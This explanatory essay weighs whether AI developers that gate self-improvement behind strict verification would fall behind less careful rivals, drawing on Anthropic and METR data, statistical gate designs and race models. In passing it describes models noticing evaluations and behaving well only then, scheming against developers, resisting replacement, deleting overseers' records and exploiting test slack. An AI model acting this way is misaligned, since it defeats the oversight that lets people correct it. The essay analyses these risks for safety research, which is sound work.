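# Would self-improving AI systems with strict verification gates be outcompeted by less careful rivals?

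## What is a verification gate, and what would it mean to be outcompeted?

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system helps to modify itself or build its successor, and the new version then helps to produce the one after it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine good enough at such work "could design even better machines". A verification gate is a rule in the loop that bars anyone from using an upgrade until specified evidence about its performance or safety is available. Collecting that evidence takes time, and rival developers may not require it. A well-known argument holds that the careful developer will therefore lose.

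### The loop as it runs today

Frontier developers, the companies and state projects whose models are among the most capable, already run part of such a loop. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

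Choosing what to try next is harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had led a work session into a detour, and asked its models for a better step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. That figure is inflated because Anthropic had picked moments where the human went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

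In September 2026 Anthropic measured AI's involvement in its own research work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks and placed them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Claude models also did the grading, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with some care.

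The evidence that AI capabilities are advancing faster is clear enough, but the size of the speedup is uncertain. The one good outside examination came from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though the speedup falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted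 most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A generation is one turn of the loop, from a proposed upgrade to its use in making the next one. The upgrade may be a whole new model or something much smaller. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools while the underlying model stays the same. It divides the loop into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that generates candidate changes, and a gate. A large developer has the same parts. Its current model does research, its staff and agents propose and train a successor, and someone decides whether to use the successor in that research.

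That decision comes before public release. Anthropic's chart of code output marks the date its staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release date. A company can therefore run long, honest checks before it sells a model and still have no gate in the loop, if its researchers were using the model all along.

### Is it better, and is it safe to use?

A gate can test two different things. A performance gate tests whether an upgrade is better than the version it replaces. The simplest kind is greedy, meaning it adopts any candidate that outscores the current version on a fixed test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* explains why this fails. A finite test gives a noisy score, and a developer that reuses the same test will gradually select for changes that suit the test. Suppose the current version answers 70% of questions correctly in the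 long run, the candidate answers 69%, and the test has 200 questions. If the two versions make their mistakes independently, the worse one will score higher about 39% of the time. The loss can then persist because the worse version does the next round of work.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a stricter design. The system adopts a change only after a verified gain, not a tie, and a round of deliberate attacks on it. The improver cannot edit the criteria, and stale tests do not count. Under these rules, a small model rose from 20% to 70% accuracy on questions kept out of the process. The experiment shows that large gains are possible under strict checking, but it provides little evidence about frontier models because the small model had a lot of room to improve.

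A safety gate tests whether an upgrade is acceptable to use, for example whether it would deceive its overseers or quietly weaken the checks on its successor. Lermen argues that these questions are harder to score than capability. A model can behave well because it has noticed the test, but it cannot fake a correct proof or working code. When researchers probed the internal reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, they detected awareness of being evaluated in 29% of transcripts, but the model mentioned it in only about 1%. A good safety score is therefore weaker evidence than an equally good coding score, and a developer needs more time to reach the same confidence.

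Performance checks and safety gates also differ in who benefits from them. A false gain in performance damages the developer's own research, so even a reckless company has a selfish reason to check for it. Much of the benefit of a safety gate goes to everybody else, while the developer alone bears the delay. If competition pushes developers to drop gates, they will probably drop safety gates first.

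The harm from a failure differs too. Under today's practice, a developer can expect to be able to go back to an earlier model, retrain or pause after a failure. Lermen worries that a strongly superhuman system with the wrong aims could prevent its own replacement, after which the developer may no longer be able to do any of these.

### Errors, delays and leads

Any gate can err by accepting a bad upgrade (false acceptance) or rejecting a good one (false rejection). *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) defines the false acceptance rate δₙ as the probability that the gate at generation *n* accepts a change if that change is unsafe, and the true positive rate TPRₙ as the probability that it accepts a change if that change is good. The false rejection rate is then 1 − TPRₙ.

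For a fixed body of evidence, a stricter threshold lowers δₙ and usually lowers TPRₙ too. To reduce both errors, the developer needs more or better evidence, which takes more time, more computing power or better tests. A strict gate can therefore make a developer miss improvements as well as slow its work. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, is the extreme case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that in a fully general setting no gate that always reaches a decision can rule out both errors, though limits on the tests and on the number of candidates restore the guarantee for the score that the tests measure.

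How much a check delays a developer depends on what its researchers do in the meantime. Under a blocking gate, capability research stops until the check is finished. Under a non-blocking gate, research continues with the last approved model, so the developer loses only the extra help the new model would have given. A waiting period sets a minimum number of days before a new model may do capability research. One example is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026) quotes and finds absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A waiting period is non-blocking if the older model keeps doing research, and it protects people only if the developer uses the time to look for problems with the new model.

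People may be the slow part of the self-improvement loop. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, while 1,000 full-time human readers can read about 100 million words a day. A gate that required people to read everything would stop the loop, so a workable gate has to rely on samples, automated summaries or tests.

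Whether a developer can keep its gate without being overtaken depends on its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. A three-month lead is more than enough for a single one-month check. But if research stops for a check that long in every generation and the rival runs no checks, the lead is gone after three generations. A lead also shrinks when the rival's research speeds up, even if the gap in test scores stays the same.

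### Three ways to lose

"Outcompeted" can mean that a rival overtakes the developer in capability, that the developer loses the customers, money and staff it needs to stay in business, or that the developer avoids both outcomes by giving up the gate.

A company with the best model still loses sales if it holds the model back for testing while others sell theirs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei also says that responsible practices helped with hiring, because many recruits joined on account of one, and that rival companies became interested in the practice once candidates told them so. This is a chief executive's favorable account of the company's own conduct, so it should be read with caution. Still, responsible practices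 could plausibly give a company an advantage in hiring where a few hundred researchers matter a great deal and can choose their employer.

A developer can also lose time without losing money. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is only weak evidence against the idea that investors punish every delay.

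This independence has limits. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* observes that AI companies' valuations depend on investors' belief in a technical edge. A developer that falls far enough behind will probably find it harder to raise money for the computing power it would need to catch up.

Dropping the gate is the defeat that outsiders find hardest to see. The company survives and its models stay near the top, so market share figures don't reveal the defeat. The developer can also keep the gate in name but lower the threshold, shorten the test or grant exceptions until it stops nothing. For anyone who cared about what the gate prevented, this outcome is at least as bad as bankruptcy, because one more frontier developer now works without an effective gate.

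### The selection argument

The best-known argument that careful systems would be outcompeted comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies evolutionary reasoning to companies as well as AI systems, arguing that firms must rely more on AI to stay competitive and that those that use it best will dominate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, concludes that among AI developers, "those that follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower and risk being out-competed".

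The argument does not assume that any developer is malicious. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, Hendrycks and colleagues hold that selection operates wherever things differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. AI developers differ in how much evidence they demand before adopting an upgrade. They pass on their habits because successful models become the basis for later ones and rivals imitate what works. If the developers that adopt upgrades sooner also improve sooner, their habits spread.

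A speed advantage matters more in self-improving AI than in, say, carmaking, because it compounds. In Lermen's simple model, research capability *C* grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to itself (d*C*/d*t* = *kC*). Suppose a fast developer doubles its capability every four months, and a gate cuts a careful developer's growth rate by a tenth. From an equal start, the fast developer is about 1.5 times as capable after two years and 2.3 times after four, and the ratio keeps growing. Customers, capital and recruits follow the leader. Careful developers then copy the leader or leave the field, until hardly any remain. Lermen notes that the model leaves out slow experiments, scarce data and hardware, and diminishing returns, any of which could hold the leader back.

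The biological comparison is also weaker than it looks. Natural selection usually works on large populations over many generations, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one firm's luck or one government's decision can matter more than any average tendency. Unlike organisms, companies can also foresee the process and agree to change it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and recommend regulation that holds every developer to a common standard. Their argument is about what happens if nobody intervenes, and it depends on three empirically testable premises.

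1. **The gate costs much time.** If a check takes days out of a cycle of many months, or runs while research continues, the difference in growth rates may be too small to matter.
2. **Carelessness carries little private penalty.** A developer that skips checks might adopt bad upgrades, repair the damage and lose customers. The more of that harm it bears itself, the less it gains by hurrying.
3. **No rule binds the rivals.** Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, claims that coordinated slowing would buy safety work time without sacrificing commercial advantage. A gate that everyone must have handicaps nobody in particular.

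A rival can overtake a careful developer because of the developer's verification gate only if the gate is actually slow. But the developer's managers could drop the gate just because they believe it is slow, or that their rivals have none.

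## How strict can a gate be before it stops improvement?

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed the strictest gate in the literature, which requires a proof that a change is an improvement before the system makes it. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and later designs use statistical evidence instead because such proofs are so hard to get.

### Proof before every change

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the machine achieves its goal over its lifetime. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which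 may replace the searcher.

The rule takes into account every better rewrite that might turn up later, because the proof must show that switching now beats searching further, and searching further includes the chance of finding those rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is globally optimal, as long as the axioms are consistent.

Some changes are easy to prove useful. If a change doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will run for years, it will plainly save more time than it takes to install. But a typical upgrade at an AI company is a newly trained model. Whether it will do better research depends on how its billions of learned numbers affect its performance on tasks that nobody has described in axioms. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Gödel machine can handle randomness by reasoning about probabilities. The hard part is getting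 an adequate formal model of a learning system, and then a proof.

Unlimited computing power would not remove the problem. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that it will miss infinitely many. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints "1", and 0 otherwise. To confirm an improvement, the gate must establish that the current version scores 0. If that version runs forever, watching it run can never confirm that score. No computer can list all the true improvements, although one can list every improvement that a proof system proves. The proof system must therefore miss infinitely many, because a programmer could add any finite number of missing improvements to the list.

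### Evidence in place of proof

Wu and colleagues keep the structure of the Gödel machine but replace the proof with a statistical test. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, another descendant, uses test scores to guide its changes.) Their protocol has five steps.

1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
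3. It opens a numbered confirmation attempt and sets aside part of an error budget before seeing any results.
4. It runs both versions on fresh tasks, and adopts the candidate only if the evidence passes the threshold.
5. It records the outcome and the budget spent, even if the attempt failed, and continues from whichever version is now in place.

Separating screening from confirmation matters because a candidate that wins a contest among many has usually had some luck, which fresh tasks remove.

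The error budget limits the risk that builds up over repeated tests. A developer that tests each candidate at a 5% error rate will probably accept a bad one eventually. Wu and colleagues instead fix a total error probability, δ, over the system's lifetime and give attempt number *k* the share δ/[*k*(*k*+1)]. These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the process runs. With a total of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the probability of ever adopting a change that fails to improve the score is at most 5%.

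One version of the confirmation test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one dollar and, on each task, bets part of the running total that the candidate will beat the current version. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 1/α dollars is at most α. The total therefore has to reach $40 on the first attempt and $2,200 on the tenth. The tester can check the total at any time without weakening the guarantee. *PACE* (2026) uses the same kind of test to stop agents from modifying themselves in response to noise, though it controls the error in each round separately.

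The guarantee holds only if the confirmation tasks are fair draws from the distribution that matters and the candidate cannot edit the evaluator, the test data or the budget records. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds the same budget into a wider agent design, which has two further problems. The system proposing the changes may learn to exploit whatever slack the test leaves, and an adopted change can alter the conditions under which the system judges it. The design includes a correction for the shift in conditions, but the design as a whole has not been proved safe.

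### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tried the gate on a small numerical problem with known answers. A program had to estimate 36 integrals to within a set tolerance, and each proposal changed how finely the program divided the interval. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals under each acceptance rule. The results with the looser tolerance were as follows.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a wrong adoption | Final success rate | Paired tests per run |
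|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt after an eight-task screen | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then confirm each at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then confirm under a lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirming changes prevented many harmful ones here, but it required about nine times as much testing. The lifetime budget added no benefit over confirming each change at 5%. With the tighter tolerance, even the quick screen produced no errors, so the additional checking was unnecessary.

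The second experiment is less favorable to strictness. Wu and colleagues simulated a stream of helpful, useless and harmful changes. The lifetime budget cut the share of runs that wrongly adopted a change from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were adoptions of changes with no effect. Confirming each change at 5% let in a harmful one in at most one run out of 2,000. The lifetime budget also missed real gains. When the largest available gains were small, it accepted 0.32 useful changes per run instead of 1.30, and final performance was about a quarter as high.

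A better test could recover only part of this loss. With at most 512 observations, the strict gate had a 4.6% chance of confirming one of those small gains on the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues calculated that the best possible test at that error level would have a 14.6% chance. The rest of the shortfall comes from requiring very strong evidence while limiting how much the gate may collect.

They also ran the protocol on an actual learning system, an image classifier. The gate accepted a change to the training schedule that raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 paired draws. It then rejected a candidate whose 0.4-point lead in development disappeared on confirmation. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, while the training took about four hours in total. This was a single run with two attempts, so it shows the procedure works in practice but provides little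 evidence about long-run error rates. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues stopped counting several earlier results as certified improvements because the evidence did not meet their own standard.

### Strictness about averages is fairly cheap

Suppose the current version passes 50% of tasks, the candidate passes 51%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of confirming the gain. If each version is tested on a separate random set of *n* tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*). A one-sided test at a 5% error rate then requires a true gain of about 2.49 standard errors, which takes about 31,000 tasks per version. At a 0.1% error rate, it requires 3.93 standard errors, or about 77,000 tasks per version.

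So cutting the error rate fiftyfold takes only two and a half times as much testing. Even the hundredth attempt under Wu and colleagues' 5% lifetime budget would need only about 138,000 tasks per version. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed. If their results differ on one task in ten, about 6,200 shared tasks are enough at the 5% level.

The number of tasks a gate needs depends much more on the size of the gain than on the error rate. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks, so a strict gate is practical for a developer whose upgrades are large but quite burdensome for one that relies on a long series of tiny gains. Tasks can also be expensive. Thirty thousand short coding problems are a minor cost for a frontier developer, but thirty thousand research projects are not.

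A strict gate stops improvement when it has too few tasks to test on. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* compares several gates on agents that answer questions or write code, using only 200 validation examples for each benchmark. It tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine gate for 900 rounds each. One accepted no updates and the other accepted three.

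The paper's own gate, TRUST, gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, whereas Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting even one. Each round uses up part of a fixed total *q*, equal to the round's error rate divided by one plus the number of updates accepted so far. A bad update accepted after nine others makes up at most a tenth of all accepted updates, so the gate can use an easier test then. The amounts used add up to no more than *q*, so the expected share is also at most *q*. The proof assumes that reusing the validation examples inflates scores by no more than a stated allowance, and the paper has no method for finding the right allowance from data.

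In the experiments, 2.78% of the updates that TRUST accepted were no better than the version they replaced, compared with 45.59% for a greedy gate. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the genuine improvements, while the greedy gate accepted 38% to 60%. Yet TRUST finished slightly ahead, with an average gain of 24.8 points against 23.6. Missing most of the good candidates did little harm because more kept appearing, and TRUST rarely lost its earlier gains.

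The formal guarantee was much weaker than these results. The settings allowed up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose ten points or more. A company might tolerate that risk for prompts it can restore in a minute, but probably not for a model that will help train its successor.

### What no gate can promise

Several theorems set limits on gates in general, but most depend on assumptions that a developer can avoid or on more upgrades than it will ever make.

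*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* asks whether a gate can accept improvements forever while keeping its total risk finite. In the notation introduced earlier, the false acceptance rates δₙ must add up to a finite number while the true positive rates TPRₙ add up to infinity. The paper proves that this is impossible for a gate that sorts upgrades by measured features, as a battery of tests does, under three assumptions:

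- Safe and unsafe upgrades overlap, meaning that any set of measurements that safe upgrades can produce may also come from unsafe ones.
- The two distributions of measurements stay the same over time.
- The false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* greater than 1.

A gate can reject unsafe upgrades only by narrowing the range of results it accepts, and because safe and unsafe upgrades have overlapping results, it rejects safe ones too. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, to turn this into TPRₙ ≤ *C*·δₙ^β, where *C* is a constant and β is less than 1. If the overlap is strong enough, β can be chosen so that *p*β > 1. The sum of the true positive rates is then finite too, and improvement eventually stops. The argument fails if the false acceptance rate falls more slowly, for example as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), even though the sum of the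 false acceptance rates is still finite.

No developer needs infinitely many upgrades, so the paper's formula for a limited number is more useful. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve, safe upgrades score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones, and the gate's false acceptance rates may add up to no more than 1. The best such gate accepts about nine of 100 safe upgrades, and about 87 of a million. But the result depends heavily on the quality of the test. With a separation of three standard deviations, the same formula gives about 75 of 100. A developer that expects a few dozen generations should worry less about the infinite case than about whether its tests separate safe upgrades from unsafe ones. The theorem also doesn't account for the size of each upgrade, and a few large ones may be enough for a developer.

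The paper proposes proof as a way for a strict gate to allow improvement. If a model is known to be safe by some margin, and nearby models can differ in behavior only by a limited amount, the gate can approve every model within a certain distance. In a demonstration on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, all 50 sampled changes inside the approved region were safe. However, "safe" meant only that the model's error at predicting text stayed below a threshold, and the experiment estimated the limit on how much behavior could differ rather than proving it. Certifying that a newly trained frontier model will not deceive anyone would require much more.

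*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves without statistics that no gate can rule out both errors. The proof uses a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a candidate exists for any gate that is itself a program and always reaches a decision. The gate must then either accept a non-improvement or reject an improvement. Letting the gate make random choices does not help, and hiding its code only makes the candidate harder to construct. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults people.

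Time limits on tests prevent this trick. Suppose each candidate gets *T* steps on a test, and the gate runs every candidate on a finite list. The gate then needs more than *T* steps, so a candidate that tries to run the gate inside itself times out and scores zero. This restores the guarantee, but only for the score under the time limit. The paper constructs a series of updates to a program that can solve ten tasks, all of them too slowly to count. Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another, and a strict gate approves it because the measured score rises. After five updates, the measured score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the program can solve without a time limit has fallen from ten to five. The paper proposes repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit.

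Another limit is on how flexible the system can become. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. The family here is every predictor the system could reach by modifying itself. If the data are independent draws from one fixed source, the system is guaranteed to learn from a finite sample, whatever that source is, only if the family's VC dimension is finite. A family that can fit any labels will fit the training examples perfectly even if it has learned nothing about new ones.

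Wang and colleagues' remedy, the Two-Gate rule, requires a clear gain on validation data and caps flexibility at a level the developer sets before looking at those data. The gain must exceed a margin τ plus twice the possible measurement error, because both the old and new scores may be off. Each accepted change therefore lowers the true error rate by at least τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 30% and cannot fall below 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. The researchers add that the system must not be able to loosen the rule.

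I would not give the flexibility theorem much weight for today's models. Large neural networks are already so flexible that such worst-case bounds are nearly useless, yet these networks often generalize well. The warning about protecting the gate is more practical, and every guarantee in this literature depends on that protection.

### Strictness about rare disasters is not

All the tests so far measure average scores, which can hide rare catastrophes. Suppose an upgrade scores one percentage point higher on ordinary tasks but, once in a million tasks, deletes the records its overseers rely on. The deletions barely change its average, so it passes. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee puts no bound on catastrophic losses.

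To bound the rate of the rare failure directly, a developer has to run many trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of one in a million, this chance falls to 5% after about three million trials. A developer that wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million therefore needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

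Here too, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many trials, whereas lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. Three million trials are manageable if each is a short question, but if each takes an AI agent a working day, 10,000 agents working in parallel would need 300 days.

Allowing only one failure per million actions is not too strict a standard, either. If 10,000 automated researchers each took 1,000 consequential actions a day, that rate would mean ten failures a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can reverse it.

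Developers who attack the model on purpose may find a flaw that random trials would take years to expose. But if they find none, they still can't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because they chose the attacks for being unusual.

### When the tests differ from real use

Even three million clean trials support a claim only about situations like the ones tested, and more trials of the same kind would not extend that claim to new situations. A new model may get tools, permissions and month-long projects that no test included. It may also write the code that later models run in, which changes the setting further.

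A model that can recognize tests, as Claude Mythos Preview sometimes appeared to, makes the problem worse. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of trials as tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the remaining 10% provide evidence about how it behaves otherwise, so the developer needs 30 million trials to get three million useful ones. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials is enough, and the developer usually doesn't know whether the model recognizes all of the tests or only some.

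This is a large part of why the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases. A safety case is a structured, auditable argument that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Greenblatt means a very demanding kind, which might have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below 0.25%. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, Greenblatt thinks there is less than a 20% chance that they will produce such a case.

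One obstacle is that the company would have to protect its model against theft by the most capable state intelligence services. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage that in four years without crippling its productivity.

The other is scheming, in which an AI pursues its own aims while pretending to share its developers' aims. Greenblatt gives about a 15% chance to an optimistic scenario in which all the evidence on scheming looks good. Even then, Greenblatt would still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% takes further evidence that favors safety by about 13 to 1. It might come from AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is scheming. But Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that control can't achieve even a tenfold reduction at a tolerable cost.

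Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. Under assumptions that Greenblatt calls quite optimistic, they might add the equivalent of six years of research. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety case showing that they were not sabotaging the research.

These figures are one researcher's judgments, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. Someone who thought the evidence could bring the probability of scheming down to 1% would need only a fourfold reduction from control, which Greenblatt considers about 75% likely to be feasible, though the security problem would remain. The argument also concerns what a company can demonstrate, and a model may well be harmless even if nobody can prove it to an auditor.

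Greenblatt does not expect companies to stop if they cannot make the case. A pause long enough to succeed would probably last many years and leave a company unable to compete unless all its major rivals also had to pause. Greenblatt also thinks a relatively responsible company should often continue, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from less careful companies. A developer that set its gate at 0.25% and could not pass it would have to choose between halting for years and lowering the threshold.

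## How much speed does a gate cost?

Few gates would halt a developer for years. In the second half of 2026, researchers and developers proposed waiting periods ranging from ten days to nine months. How much progress a developer would lose by waiting depends mostly on whether research continues in the meantime and how fast AI is improving at that point.

### When research stops for the check

Suppose each generation takes *T* days of research, and a blocking gate then stops research for *V* days. The gate takes up *V*/(*T* + *V*) of the developer's time. The table shows this share for a 14-day check, and how long a 90-day lead would last against a rival that does research equally fast and has no gate.

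| Research per generation | Share of time lost | A 90-day lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 19% | 510 days |
| 30 days | 32% | 300 days |
| 15 days | 48% | 195 days |

Six checks use up 84 days of the lead and the seventh uses up the rest, however long each cycle is. With shorter cycles, the seventh check comes sooner. This is a problem for a careful developer, because a self-improvement loop tends to shorten the research but not a fixed-length check.

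Häggström makes a similar calculation for Anthropic's 14-day wait. If today's models are six generations away from one that its developer can no longer stop, and nothing useful happens during the waits, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström treats this as a generous estimate of the extra time humanity would get. Over those six generations, it is also the most time Anthropic could lose in a race because of the waits.

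Even a gate that stops all training would probably slow progress by less than that, because people would keep having ideas during the halt. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) considers but rejects a waiting period that would block training of the next checkpoint (a saved version of a model). One reason is that the developer would build up better methods during the wait and then apply them all at once. Another is that developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each test delayed their training.

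### When research continues

Anna Wang's preferred rule lets training continue during a waiting period, but bars the developer from using a new checkpoint for anything except safety testing until the period ends. Anthropic's waiting period doesn't hold up training either, so the company loses only the extra help the new model would have provided in the meantime.

Suppose research goes *m* times as fast with the new model. During a wait of *V* days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken *V*/*m* days with the new one, so each generation loses *V*(1 − 1/*m*) days. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, a 14-day wait loses 2.3 days, and a 90-day lead lasts about 38 generations, compared with six under a blocking gate, which loses all 14 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the loss is seven days and the lead lasts 12 generations. The loss stays below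 14 days however good the new model is.

The evidence from Anthropic suggests that gates currently slow progress only a little. METR estimates that the pace of progress has doubled and that about 80% of the increase is due to AI, so the added AI assistance speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8. If researchers lost all of that assistance for 14 days, they would lose about six days of progress. A gate withholds only the newest model's share of it, so they should lose less.

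Developers can also start the waiting period early. Under Anna Wang's rule, it would begin when they send an auditor a short fingerprint of a checkpoint, which they would do for each checkpoint during training. If a developer filed a checkpoint two weeks before the end of training, it could start using that checkpoint the day training ends, and would lose only what those last two weeks added.

The formula is too simple in several ways. It leaves out the staff and computing power that checks use, and a check that finds a serious problem will set the developer back far more than the wait itself. Most importantly, the formula ignores compounding. If a new model appears every 15 days and the wait lasts 60 days, researchers are working with a model four generations old. When each generation speeds up research by 20%, the relevant *m* is 1.2⁴, or about 2.1.

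A continuous version of the calculation includes this effect. Let *x* be capability, and suppose the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model doing it. Without a gate, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, which is the exponential growth in Lermen's model. With a wait of *V* days, the model from *V* days ago does the research, so d*x*/d*t* = *k*·*x*(*t* − *V*). Growth settles into a slower exponential whose rate *r* satisfies *r* = *k*e^(−*rV*).

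| Wait | Growth rate falls by | A 90-day lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | about 3.4 years |
| 60 days | 23% | just over a year |
| 90 days | 30% | a little under ten months |

These figures apply if capability would double every four months without a gate, the rival grows at that rate, and AI does all the research. The slowdown would be smaller for a developer whose staff still do much of the research.

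### Why a two-week lag could still decide a race

If capability grows exponentially, a developer with a fixed lead in time stays more capable than its rival by a fixed ratio. For example, if capability doubles every four months, a developer 14 days ahead is about 1.08 times as capable as its rival, a gap that would rarely decide a competition between them.

In some models of self-improvement, capability grows faster than exponentially. The standard example is d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², where doubling capability doubles the *percentage* growth rate. The solution is *x* = 1/(*k*(*t*ₛ − *t*)), which becomes infinite at the date *t*ₛ, called the singularity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the leader is *s* days from its singularity and an otherwise identical rival is 14 days behind, the leader is 1 + 14/*s* times as capable. This ratio is 1.1 when the leader is 140 days away,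 2 at 14 days, and 15 at one day.

With a waiting period, capability may still rise extremely fast, but it can't become infinite on a particular date. If all research depends on the model from 14 days ago, today's speed of progress depends on that model's capability, which was finite. An ungated rival that follows the original equation does reach infinity on a particular date, so on paper it will eventually overtake any gated developer, however large the lead.

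The infinity is not literal, because chips, electricity and time for experiments would run out first. A developer whose *x* is twice its rival's also may not be able to do anything decisive with that advantage. Whether a few weeks matter in practice depends on whether growth is faster than exponential, and for how long.

That depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Suppose a 1% rise in *x* raises research effort by *a*% and raises the effort needed to sustain the same growth rate by *h*%. Then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^(1 + *a* − *h*), and growth is faster than exponential only if *a* is greater than *h*. The *x*² equation is the extreme case where *a* is 1 and *h* is 0, so improvements never get harder to find. Estimates of *a* and *h* are still rough.

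Small changes in these assumptions have large effects. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a median forecast of July 2027 for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Bodkin (2026) built a related model in *AI Takeoff* that separates two kinds of research judgment. The first is predicting which small-scale results will hold up at full scale, which AI can learn from feedback. The second is predicting which measured gains will be worth anything in real use, which is much harder to score. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model gives a date of June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast at the second, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month difference is larger than the delay from any waiting period discussed here.

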